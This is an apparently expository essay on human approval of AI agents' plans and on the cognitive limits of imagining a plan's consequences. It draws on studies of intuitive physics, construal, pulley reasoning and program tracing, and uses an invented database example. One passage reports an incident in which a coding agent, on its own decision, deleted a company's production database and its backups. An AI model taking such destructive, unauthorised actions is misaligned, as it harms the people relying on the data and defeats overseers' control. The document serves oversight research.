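# Judging AI agents' plans by imagining their consequences: the limits of mental simulation in human oversight

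## What an overseer is asked to foresee

Human oversight of AI agents means having people watch, approve, correct or stop software that acts on their behalf. One common form is approval in advance, in which the agent proposes an action and does not take it until a person has read the proposal and agreed. To have good reason to approve, the person usually has to work out, mostly in their head, what the proposal will do once it runs.

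The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and IMDA, a Singapore government authority, calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that governance frameworks offer some guidance on what overseers must be able to do, but little on whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

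### Agents, actions and plans

An agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world through software tools, often many in a row. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use such systems at work. Their paper, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, defines a software agent as one that autonomously plans and acts towards a user's goal, which excludes programs that only complete lines of code. Much of the research concerns coding agents, which write and run software and have spread quickly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite a 2025 industry survey in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

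An action is one thing an agent does, such as running a command, sending a message or deleting a file. A mistake in conversation often remains text, but *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that in live software the same mistake can delete a file, leak a secret or transfer money when nobody intended it. An action's appearance is a poor guide to how much it does, since one click can confirm a destructive operation and one typed command can do the work of many clicks.

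A plan is a list of intended steps that an agent shows before it acts. The agent may depart from it, though Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers treating the plan as an accurate account of what the agent went on to do. Even if the agent follows its plan exactly, the reader still has to work out what the consequences of those steps would be.

The overseer is whoever decides whether the agent may go ahead. This is usually the person who set the task, so they are trying to get it done and supervise it at the same time. Sometimes the overseer is another AI system.

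### Three points at which a person can judge

A person can judge each action before it runs, the whole plan before any of it runs, or the finished work. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has a mode suited to each. In Manual mode, it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it explores the project and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the user approves. In acceptEdits mode, it edits files inside the working folder without asking, and the user reviews the changes afterwards. Users can combine these, for instance by approving a plan and then each edit made under it.

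What an overseer has to predict depends on when they review the agent's work. Someone approving a single action sees the exact command but may see little of where it leads. Someone approving a plan sees how the steps fit together, but the steps are described more generally, and the agent hasn't yet found out what it will encounter. Reviewing finished work takes the least foresight, but it comes too late for some harms and can miss them altogether. Wu and colleagues note that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code the developer later reviews. They therefore treat reviewing code and approving actions as separate checks. In their survey of 203 developers, people who were careful about reviewing code were often lax about approving actions.

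Studies of working developers divide the process more finely. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing afterwards. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers and identified seven stages, including waiting, teaching the agent and fixing its work by hand. Those schemes cover everything an overseer does, while the three points of judgement cover only the places where a person has something definite to accept or refuse.

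People now judge fewer individual actions than they used to. In August 2026, when users were approving 97% of permission prompts, Anthropic began moving the job of reviewing actions in Claude Code to software. A second model now does this by default (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. If users follow that advice, they will have fewer but harder approvals to make, because the commands that still need their review will be the ones with serious consequences.

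### Running events forward in the mind

Mental simulation is one way of predicting what will happen. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it as updating an internal model of the world step by step, from starting conditions to an outcome, with each intermediate step representing a state the world would pass through. The idea goes back to Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and can therefore test a bridge in thought instead of building it and sending a train across.

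The main alternative to mental simulation is a rule of thumb. A person judging whether a tower of blocks will fall can imagine it swaying and toppling, or can apply a rule such as "tall towers fall". The rule is quicker and takes less effort, but it fails more often outside the cases it suits. Someone approving an agent's plan can also use either method. They can follow a rule of refusing anything that contains the word "delete", or they can simulate the consequences by asking which program will look for the deleted file tomorrow morning and what it will do when the file is missing.

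Researchers have not settled how much of everyday physical prediction rests on simulation, and several now favour accounts that mix it with rules. Approving an agent's plan also differs from the tasks in those experiments, which involve blocks and balls that people can see and have years of practice with, unlike a company's databases. People can mentally simulate things that are not physical, so the laboratory findings are relevant, but applying them to software is an inference that needs support from studies of people who oversee agents.

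Software also makes it hard to start the simulation from accurate information. Chen and colleagues stress that the relevant state of a computer system may be hidden, delayed or already out of date when the agent acts on it. The approver often sees even less than the agent does. Yet according to Mitchell and colleagues, an effective approver has to anticipate unintended outcomes, follow a plan of many steps, and keep in mind the agent's goal, its current state and what it has already done. Nobody represents all of this mentally. People simulate only the things that seem to matter, so their simulation cannot show failures in anything they leave out. Craik made the general point that a working model differs from the thing it imitates, so it must break down somewhere.

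### An invented example: cutting storage costs

The following case is invented. A company asks an agent to reduce what it pays to store data. The agent inspects the company's database, which holds its records in tables made up of rows, and proposes this plan:

1. List the database tables that nobody has read for 60 days.
2. Copy those tables to cheaper storage.
3. Compare the number of rows in each copy with the number in the original.
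4. Delete the originals.
5. Point the nightly backup at the new location.
6. Report the savings.

The plan looks careful. The agent picks data that seems to be out of use, copies it before deleting anything, checks the copies and keeps the backups running.

The plan leaves out three facts. The copying tool shortens long text fields without warning. The company keeps each old backup for only 30 days. Staff use one of the tables for a quarterly report, which they last ran nine weeks ago, just long enough for the table to count as unread. They will run it again five weeks after the deletion, a week late.

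The row counts match because cutting text from a row doesn't change the number of rows. The agent deletes the originals and reports its savings, and from that night the backup saves the shortened copies. On day 30 the last backup with the full text expires. On day 35 the report fails because its table is gone. Staff check the copy and find sentences cut off in the middle, then find the same thing in the backups.

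To refuse step 4, an approver would have had to suspect that the copy might lose text, and to see that counting rows could not reveal the loss. They would also have had to notice that 60 days without a reader proves little about whether a table is still needed, since someone might use it only once a quarter, and to compare how long the backups would be kept with the date of the next report. The harm depended on the combination of these conditions. If the copy had been faithful, staff could have pointed the report at the new location. If the company had kept its backups for 90 days, staff could have restored the full text. If the report had been due in the third week, someone would have found the problem while a good backup still existed. An approver who goes down the list asking whether each step sounds reasonable will probably approve all six.

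Reviewing the finished work would not have helped much either. On the evening of the deletion, the reviewer would have found lower costs, matching row counts and a working backup. The case also shows why a reversible action should be defined as one whose effects people can undo, with acceptable effort and expense, after they have seen them. The company had 30 days to undo this deletion, but nobody had a reason to in that time.

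The damage in one real incident depended on a similar hidden fact. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform, along with all its backups. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and the hosting company's interface let a single call delete both without confirmation. The damage was immediate, unlike the loss in the invented case, and the agent decided on the deletion by itself. But a person asked to approve that call would have needed to know where the backups were to foresee the damage, and that detail is easy to leave out when imagining what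 a call will do.

### Two grounds for approval

An approver using approval by predicted outcome can allow step 4 because they expect that nobody will miss these tables, and that the copies are there if someone does. An approver can also use a process check, judging the action by how the agent arrived at it and who authorised it. They would check whether anyone agreed to delete data when the company asked for lower costs, and whether anyone has opened a copy and compared the contents. If either answer is no, they could refuse step 4 without knowing that the quarterly report exists.

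Ought, a research organisation working on AI for reasoning, had already drawn a similar contrast in *The spectrum* (2022), between AI systems that developers optimise based on their final results and systems built from steps that people can understand and supervise directly. One of its examples is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of near-identical telescopes to go on, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

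The two distinctions do not match exactly. Ought classes training an AI to imitate actions that "look good to a human supervisor in foresight" as process-based, since nobody waits for the eventual result. But a supervisor using foresight is often making a forecast. For approvals, it is more useful to ask whether the decision depends on that forecast being right. For example, an approval given only because the approver expects nobody to need the tables is unjustified if someone does need them.

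In practice overseers mix the two. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews an agent's actions. The model is instructed to weigh an action's real-world impact and to decide whether the user authorised that particular action or merely something related to it. In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a code project, and the agent started deleting branches from the remote server. The reviewing model would block this, partly because the deletion is irreversible and partly because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. It would probably block step 4 too, since by default Anthropic has it block the deletion of stored data that the agent did not create and the user did not name. The user can then name the tables and approve the deletion, but much then depends on what the user expects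 to happen.

Process checks also have a weakness, as the storage plan shows. The agent compares row counts correctly, as the procedure requires, but the text is still lost. A process check is only as good as the thinking behind it, which includes predictions about what might go wrong.

Neither ground is safe by default, so the company needs to know when a person's forecast is enough to justify approving a plan, and what can replace the forecast when it isn't. The first question depends largely on evidence about how many of a plan's effects people imagine, how many steps and changes they can follow, how they reason about delays, and whether they can tell a sound prediction from a guess. There are several possible replacements. The company could require checks of how the agent reached step 4 and who authorised it. It could run the quarterly report against the copies before deleting anything.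 Or the developers who train such agents could reward only the steps that an overseer expects to work.

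## Picturing what the plan will touch

Before approvers can imagine a plan's consequences, they need a mental picture of the tables, programs, people and schedules it might affect. The most precise evidence on how people form such pictures comes from experiments with block towers, mazes and falling balls, where researchers can list everything in the scene and test which parts a person took in.

### A physics engine in the head

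The leading simulation account of how people predict physical events is the "intuitive physics engine", which Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) set out in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*. A physics engine is the part of a video game that works out how objects move and collide. It applies simple rules of motion over and over in short time steps, and its results only have to be good enough to look right. On this account, the mind does something similar. A person forms a rough three-dimensional model of the scene and runs it forward several times. Each run starts from slightly different positions, because the person is unsure exactly where things are, and may include a small nudge such as a breeze or a bump. The person then averages the results. For the question "Will this tower fall?", the judgement is

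judgement = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ) / k

where k is the number of runs and each f is the share of blocks that fell in one run. If four runs end with none, 50%, 70% and 80% of the blocks on the floor, the judgement is 50%, a middling expectation of collapse.

In the main experiment, 13 people judged 60 towers of ten blocks, seeing each tower six times and answering on a scale from 1 to 7. Battaglia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the average answers and their model's, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. When they removed the model's uncertainty, so that it computed what each tower would really do, the correlation dropped to 0.64. People's answers, reduced to yes or no, were right 66% of the time. The 0.92 correlation therefore means that the model reproduces how people judge, including their mistakes, not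 that people judge well.

One tower was delicately balanced and stood, but almost any similar tower would have fallen. People rated it among the least stable in the set. The engine accounts for this mistake because nearly every run starts from a tower slightly different from the real one, and those towers collapse. Showing people the true result after each answer did not improve their later judgements.

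The same model also matched people's answers to other questions. When people judged which way a tower would fall, their average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of the towers. When some blocks were ten times heavier than others, the model's correlation with people's answers was 0.80, compared with 0.63 for a version that ignored the weights. In the most complicated test, people imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off. Some tables had low barriers along their edges. The full model's correlation with people's answers was 0.89, and it fell to 0.68 when the model left out the barriers. This is good evidence that people took the barriers into account, though the barriers were in plain view.

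Battaglia and colleagues estimated from how much a person's answers varied that each judgement rested on about three to seven simulation runs. A few runs can be enough to average out uncertainty about where a block sits. More runs don't help when the person has left out an object, because it is missing from every run.

### Rough versions of the things in the picture

People also simplify the things they do include. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* (Bates, Yildirim and colleagues, 2018) asked people to predict how much water or honey would run past obstacles into a cup or to one side of a divider. The simulations that best matched their answers treated the liquid as about a hundred particles or fewer, while engineers use between a hundred thousand and ten million.

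People seem to do something similar with shapes, partly filling in hollows when they picture them. *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues, 2026) drew on earlier data from 178 people who watched one shape slide towards another. The stationary shape vanished partway, and people pressed a key when they thought the two had touched. They pressed about 31 milliseconds earlier when a hollow side faced the moving shape than when a bulging side did, although the true collision times were the same. In a separate task, 50 people were worse at noticing a small addition to a shape when the addition was inside a hollow.

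Filling in a bottle's hollows saves effort and does little harm when the task is to catch it. By analogy, an approver may simplify data in a similar way, though these experiments didn't test that. In the storage plan from the previous section, an approver could naturally picture each database table as a solid block that the agent moves from one place to another. Shortening the text inside the rows doesn't change the block's outline, so someone who pictures only the block would imagine a faithful copy.

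### Deciding what to include

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, worked out what an ideal planner with limited mental effort should include. They describe a task as a collection of causes and effects, such as "walking into the couch stops you". A construal, their term for the mental picture, is a subset of that collection. Its value is

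VOR(c) = U(π꜀) − |c|

Here c is the construal, and π꜀ is the best plan someone could make by considering only what c contains. U(π꜀) measures how well that plan works in the real world, and |c| is the number of causes and effects in the picture, which serves as a penalty for mental effort. VOR stands for "value of representation". In the paper's example, a person drags a coffee table across a living room. If their mental picture includes the table but leaves out the couch behind them, the plan seems fine until they back into the couch. Adding the couch takes a little more effort but prevents the collision, so the better construal includes it. Choosing a mental picture by this standard is called value-guided construal.

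To test the idea, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People said they were more aware of the obstacles that the formula includes. A second set of mazes contained obstacles that were far from the best route but mattered for choosing it, and the formula predicted people's memory there too. Its predictions still held after the researchers allowed for what other people remembered from looking at the mazes or following someone else's route without planning.

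If approvers did the same with software, the details they left out would mostly be ones that didn't matter, and there would be less to worry about. But the formula is hard to accept as a description of how anyone thinks, because scoring a construal requires knowing how its plan would fare in the full world, including everything the construal omits. Ho and colleagues computed their predictions by trying every possible subset of obstacles. Seven obstacles give 128 subsets, and 20 would give more than a million. They said explicitly that they were testing whether people's pictures look optimal, and they left open how people arrive at them.

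People also depart from the optimum. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the maze data and ran a new experiment. They found that people who had noticed an obstacle tended to notice the ones beside it, even irrelevant ones, and to be less aware of those farthest away. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for how useful each obstacle was, so an obstacle's position affects whether people notice it, apart from its relevance.

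### Adding things as the imagined path meets them

A newer model explains how someone could build a good mental picture without first examining everything. In January 2026, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, proposed that people build the picture while they simulate. They begin with almost nothing in it, only the moving object, its goal and whatever features never change. Then they repeat four operations:

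1. **Simulate.** Move the imagined object one step along its path.
2. **Look ahead.** Check the real scene close to the imagined position for anything that might get in the way.
3. **Encode.** Add whatever turned up to the mental picture, so that the next steps take it into account.
4. **Forget.** Drop, with some probability, objects that have not been relevant for a while.

In a maze, this means the person imagines a route to the goal as if the obstacles they haven't noticed weren't there. They follow it until an obstacle blocks it, add that obstacle to the picture and plan a new route from that point. An obstacle far from the final route can therefore end up in the picture if an earlier imagined route ran into it. With a falling ball, the person's attention follows the imagined ball down, and they add whatever comes within a small circle around it. The model repeats this process many times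 and records how often each object ends up in the picture.

Chen and colleagues compared this Just-in-Time model with value-guided construal, using Ho and colleagues' maze data and new experiments. In their own experiments, people predicted where a ball would land after dropping through obstacles, then had to say where one of the obstacles had been. In two of the maze experiments, the obstacles were hidden until people moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could record which ones each person inspected. The table gives each model's correlation with what people did.

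| Task and measure | Just-in-Time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Maze: memory for obstacles | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Maze: obstacles people uncovered, first set | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Maze: obstacles people uncovered, second set | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Falling ball: memory for obstacles (220 people) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Falling ball: scenes built to separate the models (50 people) | 0.84 | −0.65 |

Both models do well on the two ordinary memory tests, largely because their predictions there are nearly the same. For the last test, Chen and colleagues built scenes where the predictions conflict. In some, the ball was certain to hit an obstacle but would have landed in the same place without it. In others, the ball would hit an obstacle only about half the time, but hitting it would change where the ball landed. Value-guided construal implies that people should ignore the first kind of obstacle and remember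 the second. People remembered the first kind better, because they had pictured what the ball would hit, whether or not that changed where it landed.

Another experiment, with 100 people, used pairs of scenes that looked almost identical but in which the ball took different paths. People chose correctly 69% of the time when tested on obstacles in the ball's path, which is better than chance, but did no better than guessing on obstacles the ball never reached.

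The model fit the falling-ball data best with the rate of forgetting set to zero, so those data support the first three operations but provide little evidence about the fourth. Chen and colleagues also had to adapt value-guided construal to the ball task, because Ho and colleagues had designed it for planning a route. Even so, a correlation of −0.65 means that people's memory tended to be the opposite of what the adapted formula predicted.

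### When the consequence lies off the path

Chen and colleagues point out that their two tasks share features that make looking ahead easy. Objects always have to be close together to affect each other, so someone who checks only the area around the imagined ball will find everything that can deflect it. The scene also stays visible throughout, so people only have to glance at it whenever they need a detail for the simulation.

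Plans for software often have neither feature. Any conclusion about how this affects approvers is an inference from the block and maze experiments, whose participants were not judging software. A report depends on a database table because its instructions contain the table's name. The two can sit on different servers, belong to different departments and be used months apart. Because distance doesn't determine which programs use a table, the approver can't find them by searching nearby. The approver also usually sees a short list of steps, not the company's systems, so when their mental simulation needs a detail that the list omits, they can't get it by glancing at the screen.

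Suppose an approver reads the storage plan in the Just-in-Time way. They start with the unread tables, the cheaper storage and the goal of saving money. When they imagine the copying step, they look ahead and find the row comparison, which addresses the worry that a copy might be incomplete. When they imagine the deletion, they look for anything that still needs the originals. The plan mentions the nightly backup, so they add it to the picture and see that the next step points it at the new location. Their simulation ends with lower costs and no problems.

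The approver never pictures the quarterly report, which isn't mentioned in any step of the plan and won't run until five weeks after the deletion. If they imagine the plan again more slowly, they will picture the same steps and objects and reach the same result. This mistake differs from the one people made about the balanced tower, where they could see all the blocks but misjudged how they would behave. The approver may understand what happens to a report when its table is deleted, but they don't apply that knowledge because they haven't pictured the report.

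Some software plans should be much easier for a person to picture. If an agent proposes to rename something that only one short file uses, and that file is open on the screen, the person can see everything the change could affect. Picturing the effects gets harder as the change connects to more things that are off the screen.

Approvers can partly make up for what the screen lacks by drawing on memory. Chen and colleagues suggest that the same step-by-step search might operate over ideas retrieved from memory, and that in familiar places people may have a suitable picture before they begin to simulate. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, observe that people facing a new situation can call on relevant considerations from a wide range of background knowledge, and explore the hypothesis that they use this knowledge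 to build a mental model for that situation. An accountant who prepares the quarterly report might well think of that report on reading "tables that nobody has read for 60 days", but an engineer who joined last month has no such memory to call on.

### The reasoning that comes before the simulation

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist, had argued earlier that simulation explains much less of human physical reasoning than its supporters think. In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2014), they argue that someone has to set up a simulation before running it and check afterwards whether the result makes sense, and that neither step is itself simulation.

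Setting up a mental simulation includes choosing what to simplify. A weight swinging on a string can be pictured as a single point moving along a fixed arc if the string stays taut. This picture leaves out the possibility that the string might go slack, tangle or snap, so the person has to recognise whether any of these could happen before starting the simulation.

Davis and Marcus add that simulation needs a fully specified starting point, at whatever level of detail it uses, while people often reason well with far less. People know that an eel in a closed tank will stay there. To conclude this by simulation, they would have to know how eels swim and try out many possible movements. They can conclude it immediately from the rule that things in closed containers stay inside them. Likewise, an approver who follows the rule that unread data may still matter to somebody has a reason to look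 further, without having to predict who that might be.

In other cases, the imagined scene is a result of reasoning already done. Davis and Marcus discuss a bridegroom who considers telling a risqué joke in his wedding toast, pictures his bride's horrified face, and decides against it. He could picture that face only because he had already worked out how she would take the joke. Similarly, an approver who imagines the quarterly report failing has already done the hard part, which was thinking of the report.

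People don't always use the relevant knowledge they have, so even the accountant might approve the deletion. Davis and Marcus retell an incident the psychologist Rebecca Lawson described in 2006. Lawson, an experienced scuba diver, swam out to a boat to fetch weight belts for herself and two friends. She put on her own, took one in each hand, slipped into the water and sank. She had handled such belts for years and knew that her own was adjusted to leave her only just buoyant. She dropped the two spare belts and reached the ladder, and the mistake seemed obvious to her only afterwards.

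In one of several replies from supporters of simulation, Chen and colleagues argue that people don't need to hold all of a complicated scene in mind, because they can add a few objects as they become relevant. Critics, including Davis and Marcus, had doubted that anyone could picture such a scene in enough detail to simulate it. In 40 computer-generated mazes, Chen and colleagues' model represented fewer objects on average than value-guided construal did, without producing worse plans.

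Davis and Marcus list many systematic errors in physical reasoning as evidence against an accurate physics engine in the head. Gizdov and colleagues reply that no mental simulation could be perfectly accurate, and that a mind that relies on shortcuts should be expected to make errors, as engineers' simulations do. The filled-in hollows they describe are one case where a specific shortcut explains a specific error. That shortcut doesn't explain every mistake on Davis and Marcus's list, and a theory that allows enough shortcuts risks being able to explain anything.

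Several supporters of simulation also make weaker claims for it than the ones Davis and Marcus attack. Bates and colleagues treat it as one of several systems for understanding physical scenes, and Battaglia and colleagues found signs that people fall back on simpler rules when simulating would take too much time and precision. Davis and Marcus accept that simulation works well for prediction when a person has complete information, a reasonably good theory of the system, and a moderate range of time and space to consider.

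Only the objection about setting up the simulation still has force for someone approving an agent's plan. The Just-in-Time model shows how a person can fill in a picture with little effort once they know what to follow and where to look. But the instructions in these experiments told people which object to follow, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a more advanced version would have to explain how people start in an arbitrary scene. An approver reading "delete the originals" has to decide for themselves what to follow. They could follow the files, the monthly bill, or the people who will want the data later, and their choice affects what else they notice.

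One remedy is to find what depends on the tables before imagining what deleting them would do. The approver could have someone search the company's reports, scheduled jobs and programs for the tables' names, and put the results next to the deletion step. This search would replace the looking ahead that people do by eye in a maze. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found that people's awareness came closer to the ideal selection when the relevant obstacles were concentrated on one side of the maze, which is a modest reason to care about the layout as well. In the storage example, the search would find the quarterly report if staff had saved its instructions somewhere searchable. If someone types the request by hand every quarter, the search would find nothing, and an approver who concluded that nothing depended on the tables could become more confident in a picture that still lacked the report.

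## Following the steps in order

Suppose the search succeeds, and the approver sees the quarterly report listed beside the deletion step in the storage plan. They now know that the report depends on the tables. To work out how the plan will affect it, they still have to imagine the steps in order, starting with the copying step. Psychologists have studied this kind of reasoning closely using drawings of pulleys.

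### One part at a time

When someone pulls the free end of a rope that runs over several pulleys, every part of the system moves at once. But people looking at a still drawing of it work out the motion of one part, then of the part it touches, and so on along the causal chain from the rope to the weight, according to the psychologist Mary Hegarty in *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning*. She calls this mental animation and describes it as piecemeal. The evidence comes from how long people take, where they look and what they get wrong.

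In *Individual differences in mental animation during mechanical reasoning*, Hegarty and Sims (1994) showed students a diagram of a pulley system with a sentence about how one part would move, and asked whether the sentence was true. They chose students who had scored high or low on a paper-folding test, a standard measure of spatial ability. In the first experiment, with 33 students and two pulley systems, correct answers about the first system took an average of 7.1 seconds for parts near the start of the chain, 8.7 seconds for the middle and 11.1 seconds for the end. If the students had pictured the whole machine running and then looked at the part in question, all three times should have been similar. Sentences about what was attached to what, which need no imagined motion, took about five seconds wherever the part was.

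In a second experiment, Hegarty and Sims tracked the eyes of 20 students. The students looked at the part in question and at the parts before it in the chain. They spent less than 7% of their time on the diagram looking at parts after it.

In the first experiment, errors also increased along the chain, but only among students with low spatial ability. They got 2% of answers wrong for parts at the start of the first pulley system, 8% in the middle and 42% at the end. Guessing would give 50%, so by the end they were doing little better than chance. Students with high spatial ability got fewer than 3% of answers wrong overall, with no reliable increase along the chain. The two groups took about the same time, so response times would not have shown which students were making more errors.

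The low scorers could read the diagrams well enough, since they made few mistakes about what was attached to what. Hegarty and Sims left open whether the low scorers drew a wrong conclusion at some step, or drew the right ones and then lost track of them.

### A small machine and a smaller memory

Hegarty built a computer model to see what losing track would look like. The model has a limited working memory, the store that holds information while a person uses it. Its task is to work out how the parts move in a simple system of two pulleys, five stretches of rope and a weight. It takes in how a part is attached, then applies a rule to get that part's motion from the motion of the part next to it. With unlimited memory, the model finishes in 12 cycles.

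Hegarty then limited the total activation of the parts in memory. Each part has an activation between 0 and 1, which represents how available it is, and the rules can only use parts with an activation of at least 0.5. With a limit of 4, the model can keep four parts fully active, but when a fifth arrives, all five drop to 0.8. The table shows the run with this limit.

| Cycles | Motion the model works out | Parts in memory | Activation |
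|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | First stretch of rope | 1 | 1 |
| 3–4 | Rope over the first pulley | 2 | 1 each |
| 5–6 | First pulley and the next stretch of rope | 4 | 1 each |
| 7–8 | Rope under the second pulley | 5 | 0.8 each |
| 9–10 | Second pulley and the last stretch of rope | 7 | 0.66 for the two newest, 0.53 for the rest |
| 11–12 | Weight | 8 | 0.8 for the weight, 0.53 for the two before it, 0.43 for the rest |

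The model barely finishes. By the end, the five oldest parts have fallen below 0.5, but this does no harm because no remaining rule uses them.

With a capacity of 3, the model stops at cycle 8. The next two parts would bring the number in memory to seven, leaving an average of about 0.43 for each, which is too little for the rules to use. Like the students with low spatial ability, this version gets the early parts right and fails on the later ones.

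In a third version, Hegarty kept the limit at 3 but added rules that delete a part from memory once the model has computed its motion, unless it's connected to a part whose motion is still to be computed. This version also finishes. People who are good at these problems may have more memory or may manage the same amount better, and Hegarty thinks both differences exist. The limits of 3 and 4 were set to reproduce a pattern of errors on one small machine, so they shouldn't be read as the size of human memory.

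Clearing is safe only if the person knows what later steps will need. A drawing of pulleys shows how the parts connect. In the storage plan, an approver who sees the row counts match at step 3 could easily stop thinking about what the copies contain. But step 5 depends on their contents, because from that night on, the backup saves whatever they contain.

### Putting the intermediate results on paper

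Writing is another way to free up memory. Hegarty reports a 1997 experiment she ran with Steinhoff in which some people could write on the diagrams, for example by drawing an arrow on each part as they worked out its direction. Only about half did. Among people with low spatial ability, those who took notes made fewer errors than those who didn't.

This fits the model, since an arrow on paper takes up no memory. But the people in the experiment chose whether to write, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways. The result is a reason to offer approvers somewhere to keep notes, though it doesn't show how much they would gain from being required to use it.

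For the storage plan, an approver could write down where the full text exists after each stage:

- **Before the plan runs:** the originals and the backups.
- **After the copying:** the originals, the backups and, if the tool copies everything, the copies.
- **After the deletion:** the older backups and, if the tool copies everything, the copies.
- **After 30 days:** the copies, if the tool copies everything.

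An approver with an ordinary memory can see the problem in the last line, which is that the company's only full record will depend on an "if" that nobody has checked. But they need to know that the backups expire, and they have to think to ask where the full text is.

### From pulleys to commands

There is direct evidence that solving pulley problems depends on spatial memory. Sims and Hegarty (1997), in *Mental animation in the visuospatial sketchpad*, had 40 students solve pulley problems while remembering either a pattern of dots in a grid or a list of letters. The pulley problems and the memory task interfered with each other more when students were remembering dots than when they were remembering letters. Someone reading a list of commands instead of a drawing of a machine probably relies more on memory for words and symbols, so skill at pulley problems may be a weak predictor of skill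 at approving plans.

People also stop simulating when they find an easier method. Hegarty's *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* describes experiments in which Schwartz and Black gave people problems about gears. People first imagined each gear turning, then noticed that two interlocking gears always turn in opposite directions and used that rule instead. Experienced software engineers have many such rules. An engineer who knows that renaming a file will break a program that opens it by name doesn't have to picture the failure.

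Reading a program and working out what it will do, which programmers call tracing, is closer to an approver's task. Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) point out in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* that a program's state is intangible. A cook who loses their place in a recipe can look at the ingredients on the counter, but someone tracing a program on paper has to remember the current value of a variable (a named slot that holds a piece of data) or work it out again.

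In the first experiment, 15 people who could read the programming language Python saw ten pairs such as "x = 4", for two seconds each, and then tried to recall each name's value. They averaged 6.5 correct when the names were single letters and 7.2 when they were ordinary nouns, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Five of the 15 averaged nine or more with both kinds of name. The participants only had to remember the values, while someone tracing a program also has to calculate.

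Crichton and colleagues also found that people under memory load swapped values between variables. A swap may be harder to notice than forgetting, because the person still has a value for each variable. An approver could similarly remember that one of two storage locations has a 30-day limit but attach the limit to the wrong one.

People also differ in the order they read. Consider this four-line program:

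1. a = 4
2. b = a + 3
3. c = 9 − 2
4. print b − c

One way to trace the program is to start at the top and remember each value (a is 4, b is 7 and c is 7), which gives 0. The other is to start at the last line, see that it needs b, go up to find b, see that b needs a, and so on. Crichton and colleagues found that about half of their participants traced such programs from the top and the rest worked backwards. Those who worked backwards made more memory errors, probably because they had to keep one unfinished question in mind while answering another. The difference disappeared when the programs contained functions, which are named blocks of code that lines elsewhere can call. With functions, even someone who starts at the top has to jump around.

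Working backwards has another drawback for anyone judging an agent's plan. In the four-line program, both routes lead to the same answer. Crichton and colleagues note that this is harder to rely on when a program changes something outside itself, such as a file, because the reader may not follow the changes in order. Many of an agent's actions are changes of this kind. If the storage plan had put the row comparison after the deletion, it would have had the same six steps but no originals left to compare with the copies. An approver who goes straight to the deletion and then looks back to see whether the plan includes a check could miss that the check comes too late.

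The closest match to the pulley results comes from mental arithmetic, even though it involves no moving parts. Crichton and colleagues describe a 1978 study in which Graham Hitch modelled the errors people make when they add large numbers in their heads. In his model, the chance of forgetting an intermediate result, such as a digit already worked out, rose steeply with the number of calculations done since.

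These studies suggest that the pattern carries over from pulleys to commands. People go through a plan in pieces, they have to hold on to intermediate results, and the results they have held longest are the most at risk. The specific numbers probably don't carry over, because a line of Python has an exact meaning that the reader can look up, whereas "copy those tables" stands for a lot of code that the approver never sees. But an approver rarely needs exact values. They only need to know whether something important will break, and a rough trace is sometimes enough for that.

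### How experienced people test an option

Many approvers are experts, and experts have ways of coping with long chains. In *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, the psychologist Gary Klein (1997) reports a study of commanders who direct firefighters at the scene of a fire. He and his colleagues examined 156 decisions from more than 30 difficult incidents. They had expected the commanders to compare at least two options, but the commanders said they didn't compare options at all. More than 80% of the decisions took less than a minute.

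Klein's explanation is called the recognition-primed decision model. A commander sees what kind of fire it is, and a typical response comes to mind. If the commander has any doubt about it, they imagine carrying it out in this building. If nothing goes wrong in the imagined version, they give the order. If something does, they try to repair the plan, and if they can't, they move on to the next most typical response.

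Chess players do something similar. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, describes how the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked skilled players to think aloud over a complicated position. They took one move at a time, imagined how the game would continue for several moves, looked for ways around any problem they found, and ended with an overall reaction to the resulting position, such as "Take it away!" They rarely listed the strengths and weaknesses of different moves.

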